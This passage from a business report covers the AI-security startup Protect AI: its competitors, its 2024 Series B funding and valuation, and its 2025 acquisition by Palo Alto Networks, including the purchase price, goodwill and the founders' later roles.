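Protect AI had competitors in LLM security. One was Lakera, which Citi's investment arm had backed (Carbonara, Arnon and colleagues, *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts*). In Li and Liu's test, Lakera's detector beat Protect AI's free one, correctly passing 88% of the harmless sentences that contained suspicious words and catching 53% of attacks. Globes' *Palo Alto Networks mulls buying AI security co for $700m* (2025) listed Prompt, Lasso, Apex and AIM as Israeli companies in the same field.

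These companies alone do not disprove the claim, since Protect AI could have been the only one to cover everything from model files to chatbots. But its announcements did not support the word "only", and "end-to-end" has no agreed meaning. In March 2024, before Protect AI bought it, SydeLabs described its own planned platform as covering "the entire development lifecycle" of generative AI. Protect AI sold an unusually broad set of tools, but Recon did not cover four of the ten OWASP risks, and an MLBOM could not detect poisoned training data.

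### The Series B

Protect AI announced its $60 million Series B on 1 August 2024. Evolution Equity Partners led the round, as it had the Series A. The new investors were 01 Advisors, StepStone Group and Samsung, and Acrew Capital, Boldstart Ventures, Knollwood Capital, Pelion Ventures and Salesforce Ventures invested again. KED Global, a Korean business news site, reported that the size of Samsung's investment was undisclosed. The round brought the company's total funding to $108.5 million, including $13.5 million from the seed round and $35 million from the Series A.

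GeekWire and KED Global reported a valuation of $400 million, while Globes cited $460 million from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investments. Both figures are correct, as Bloomberg's *Samsung Joins Funding for AI Security Startup Valued at $400 Million* (2024) gives $400 million as the valuation before the investment and $460 million as the valuation after it. The investors in this round therefore received about 13% of the company.

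Evolution already owned shares when it led the round, so it had reason to want a high valuation for its existing shares and a low price for its new ones. The participation of three new investors gives the $400 million valuation some outside support. Protect AI did not publish its revenue, so it is hard to judge whether the valuation was reasonable.

Protect AI bought SydeLabs before the Series B closed. It planned to spend the money from the round on sales and customer support, research and development, and its reseller programme. One of its partners, World Wide Technology, a technology supplier with $20 billion in annual revenue, could introduce its products to far more large organisations than a small sales team could reach.

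Protect AI had 75 employees in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore and planned to hire another 50 by the end of the year, GeekWire reported. The team had tripled from 25 at the time of the Series A, which is growth of 200%, although Protect AI claimed in the funding announcement that it had grown by 300% in a year. Eleven of the new employees came through the Laiyer and SydeLabs deals.

Richard Seewald of Evolution said Protect AI's customers included "national security organizations" and Fortune 500 companies, but the announcement did not name them or say how many there were. It also did not list In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, among the company's backers. In-Q-Tel's involvement would have given some support to the claim about national security customers, which otherwise relied on the word of the company and its lead investor.

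Swanson told Bloomberg that public companies had already approached Protect AI about buying it. He said the company had no plans to sell "right now" and intended to "grow as big as we possibly can".

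## Leaders, sale price and remaining cash, 2025

Nine months after Swanson said Protect AI had no plans to sell, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy it. The companies announced the deal on 28 April 2025, as the RSA security conference opened in San Francisco, but did not disclose the price. The same day, Palo Alto Networks launched Prisma AIRS, its own set of tools for securing AI systems.

The deal still needed regulators' approval, and Palo Alto Networks expected to complete it by the first quarter of its 2026 financial year (August to October 2025), according to the announcement as reprinted by Pipeline. It closed on 22 July 2025, nine days before the end of the buyer's 2025 financial year. That year's audited accounts therefore include the purchase, and Note 8 of Palo Alto Networks' *Form 10-K* (2025) gives figures for Protect AI, which had kept its finances private.

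### Who ran the company

All three founders were still running the company at the sale, with Swanson as chief executive, according to GeekWire.

Below them, Diana Kelley was chief information security officer by July 2023. GeekWire's report on the sale names only the founders, so it does not show whether Kelley still held the post in April 2025. Charlie McCarthy was the company's MLSecOps director, and Jessica Souder was responsible for government and defence.

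Protect AI had made large claims in Souder's field with little public evidence. In April 2025, Boldstart Ventures thanked its fellow investors, including In-Q-Tel, the US intelligence agencies' investment firm. In-Q-Tel's backing makes the claim of national security customers more believable, but it doesn't show that any agency had a contract with the company.

The board's membership is less certain. Mark Kraynak of Acrew and Ed Sim of Boldstart joined at the seed round. In its thread about the sale, Boldstart thanked "fellow board members", which suggests that Sim was still a director, but it did not name the others. Evolution Equity Partners probably also had a seat, since it had led both later rounds.

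Protect AI had about 120 employees in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, according to GeekWire, which took the number from LinkedIn. AIM Research's *AI Has to Be Secured by Design Says Palo Alto CEO* gives the same figure. LinkedIn counts depend on people updating their profiles, but this one is plausible because the company's August 2024 hiring plan would have brought it to 125 employees by the end of that year.

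### How much Palo Alto Networks paid

Three estimates of the price circulated in April 2025. GeekWire's sources put it "north of $500 million". Globes' *Palo Alto Networks confirms acquisition of Protect AI* (2025) repeated the newspaper's earlier estimate of $650 million to $700 million. Boldstart's headline gave "$700M+", although the text below it listed the price as undisclosed.

The accounts give a purchase consideration of $634.5 million, made up of $607.4 million in cash and $27.1 million in replacement share awards. GeekWire's report was therefore correct but imprecise, and the low end of Globes' range was $15.5 million too high. The share awards may explain Boldstart's higher figure, although Boldstart, as an investor, also had a reason to exaggerate.

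Startup employees usually receive part of their pay in shares or options that they earn gradually, often over four years. A company that buys the startup can replace the unearned part with awards of its own shares. In the buyer's accounts, the part of the new awards' value that corresponds to work done before the sale counts towards the price. The rest counts as pay for future work, and the buyer records it as an expense over the following years. If an employee is one year into a four-year award when the sale closes, roughly a quarter of the new award's value counts towards the price.

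Palo Alto Networks issued $106.5 million of replacement awards and counted $27.1 million of them, about a quarter, in the price. The remaining $79.4 million was for future service. Adding that to the recorded price of $634.5 million gives $713.9 million, which would justify "$700M+".

Boldstart did not explain its figure, so this is only a likely reading. The match cannot be exact, because Boldstart published its headline in April and the buyer valued the awards in July. Palo Alto Networks paid $634.5 million for the company, while the $713.9 million includes money that employees would receive only if they stayed. The awards for future service average about $660,000 across 120 people, but the filing does not show how the company divided them.

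The recorded price was about 5.8 times the $108.5 million Protect AI had raised and 1.4 times its $460 million valuation after the Series B. Neither ratio measures an investor's return. Boldstart and Acrew bought most of their first shares when the company was worth far less than in 2024, so their gains must have been much larger than those of funds that first invested in the Series B. The 1.4 ratio is only a rough guide to the Series B investors' return, because some of the price went to employees as share awards and any shares issued after the round would have reduced each investor's portion. Venture investors also tend to hold preferred shares, which can entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Protect AI's investors did not publish their terms or the size of their stakes.

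### The cash that remained

Protect AI had $50.5 million in cash when the sale closed. It had raised $108.5 million, so since 2022 it had spent roughly $58.0 million more than its income. This estimate assumes that the company had no loans and that all the investors' money went to it, not to earlier shareholders selling their shares.

The $58 million had to cover salaries, computing and whatever cash the company paid for huntr, Laiyer AI and SydeLabs. Spread over the 40 months from Boldstart's first investment to the sale, that is about $1.5 million a month. Spending was surely higher by 2025, when the company had 120 people to pay, but even at twice that average the remaining cash would have lasted more than a year.

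A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to have forced the sale. Swanson explained the sale in the announcement by saying that Palo Alto Networks had the "operational scale" to extend Protect AI's work to organisations of all sizes.

Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI's $50.5 million in cash with the company, so the price net of that cash was $584.0 million.

### What the buyer recorded in its accounts

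Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays above the estimated value of the acquired company's identifiable assets minus its liabilities. Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's developed technology at $70.0 million, added the $50.5 million in cash, and subtracted $1.8 million because the company's other liabilities exceeded its other assets by that amount. The total was $118.7 million, so the remaining $515.8 million of the $634.5 million price, or 81%, was goodwill.

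Palo Alto Networks attributed the goodwill mainly to Protect AI's "assembled workforce" and to the benefits it expected from building the technology into its own platforms. The filing does not divide the goodwill between the two. The mention of the workforce is weak evidence that the company wanted the team more than the products. Accounting rules do not let a buyer list a workforce as a separate asset, so its value has to go into goodwill, and Palo Alto Networks used nearly identical wording when it bought three other security startups, Cider, Dig and Talon.

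The same filing has figures for comparison from those three purchases and from a different kind of deal, the purchase of IBM's QRadar business, which sold software for detecting attacks. Percentages are shares of the purchase consideration.

| Purchase | Completed | Price | Developed technology | Customer relationships | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | July 2025 | $634.5m | $70.0m (11%) | none listed | $515.8m (81%) |
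| IBM QRadar assets | August 2024 | $1,142.6m | $12.0m (1%) | $464.0m (41%) | $700.7m (61%) |
| Talon | December 2023 | $458.6m | $131.4m (29%) | none listed | $236.9m (52%) |
| Dig | December 2023 | $255.4m | $45.4m (18%) | none listed | $186.4m (73%) |
| Cider | December 2022 | $198.3m | $27.8m (14%) | none listed | $164.6m (83%) |

Protect AI was the most expensive of the four startups, but its technology made up the smallest share of the price. Palo Alto Networks paid less for Talon, which made a secure web browser for businesses, but valued its technology at nearly twice as much as Protect AI's. Most of the price of Protect AI was for what Palo Alto Networks expected to do with its people and products after the purchase. The $70.0 million assigned to Protect AI's technology is an accounting estimate based on a useful life of five years, and does not measure how well the tools worked.

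Palo Alto Networks' accounts give no separate value for Protect AI's customer relationships, which is the closest they come to evidence about Protect AI's sales. In the QRadar deal, Palo Alto Networks was buying IBM's customers and their contracts, and it valued those relationships at $464.0 million. If Protect AI had had many customers on long contracts, the accounts would probably have included an entry for them.

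The company could still have had sales. GeekWire described it as serving Fortune 500 companies, and Boldstart listed among its early strengths that the founders would sell to the first ten or more customers themselves. Some of those customers may already have been buying from Palo Alto Networks, which would make their relationships with Protect AI worth less to it. The three other startups have no such entry either, so its absence is normal when Palo Alto Networks buys young companies.

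The filing gives only a loose upper limit on Protect AI's revenue. Palo Alto Networks did not publish combined results, which would have shown its revenue as if it had owned the acquired businesses all along, because the effect of its acquisitions was not material. Its own revenue that year was $9.2 billion, so Protect AI could have had annual sales of tens of millions of dollars and still added less than 1%.

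All the values assigned to Protect AI's assets, including those above, were preliminary, and the buyer had until 22 July 2026, 12 months after completion, to revise them. The next quarterly accounts, Palo Alto Networks' *Form 10-Q* (2025), cover the period to 31 October 2025 and show total goodwill unchanged at $4,567 million and no adjustment for Protect AI. Any later change would appear in the annual report for fiscal 2026.

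### The founders at Palo Alto Networks

Palo Alto Networks said in the announcement that it expected Protect AI's founders and employees to join it. Swanson became vice president of product for AI security, according to the biography the company published. The main product in that area is Prisma AIRS. In October, three months after the sale closed, Swanson wrote the company's post introducing the product's second version, *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

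Prisma AIRS does much of what Protect AI's products did. The annual report lists its functions as scanning models, checking how AI systems are set up, red teaming, protecting running applications and securing AI agents. Guardian, Radar, Recon and Layer covered the first four, and Boldstart's list of Protect AI's products in April 2025 also included protection for agents. But Palo Alto Networks launched Prisma AIRS almost three months before it owned Protect AI, so the product cannot have started as a renamed version of Protect AI's tools.

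Anand Oswal, a senior vice president at Palo Alto Networks, justified the purchase with an argument for specialist tools that Swanson had made to Congress. Oswal said that AI applications bring risks that "traditional security tools can't adequately handle". Palo Alto Networks nevertheless placed Prisma AIRS in its network security business, alongside its firewalls.

The purchase was also small by Palo Alto Networks' standards. The company agreed to buy CyberArk, an identity security company, for about $25 billion, nearly 40 times what it paid for Protect AI. In Palo Alto Networks' *Letter from our Chair*, chief executive Nikesh Arora called Prisma AIRS "the most comprehensive AI security platform available today", much as Protect AI had described its own platform a year earlier. The letter did not mention Protect AI and gave far more space to CyberArk.

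Swanson still had the same job in March 2026, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on Prisma AIRS 3.0. Swanson told analysts that the industry was moving from "AI that talks" to "AI that acts", and that organisations were "blind to what AI does" even if they monitored what it said.

Dehghanpisheh leads the go-to-market team for AI security at Palo Alto Networks, according to *Daryan Dehghanpisheh*, a speaker profile from 4YFN, a startup event held alongside the Mobile World Congress trade fair in Barcelona. The profile is undated but most likely describes the position in early 2026, because Dehghanpisheh could not have held the post before the sale and the event takes place around March.

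Ahmed's position in 2026 is less certain. Palo Alto Networks has published a biography of Ahmed, which fits the plan for all three founders to join but does not show that Ahmed still worked there in 2026.
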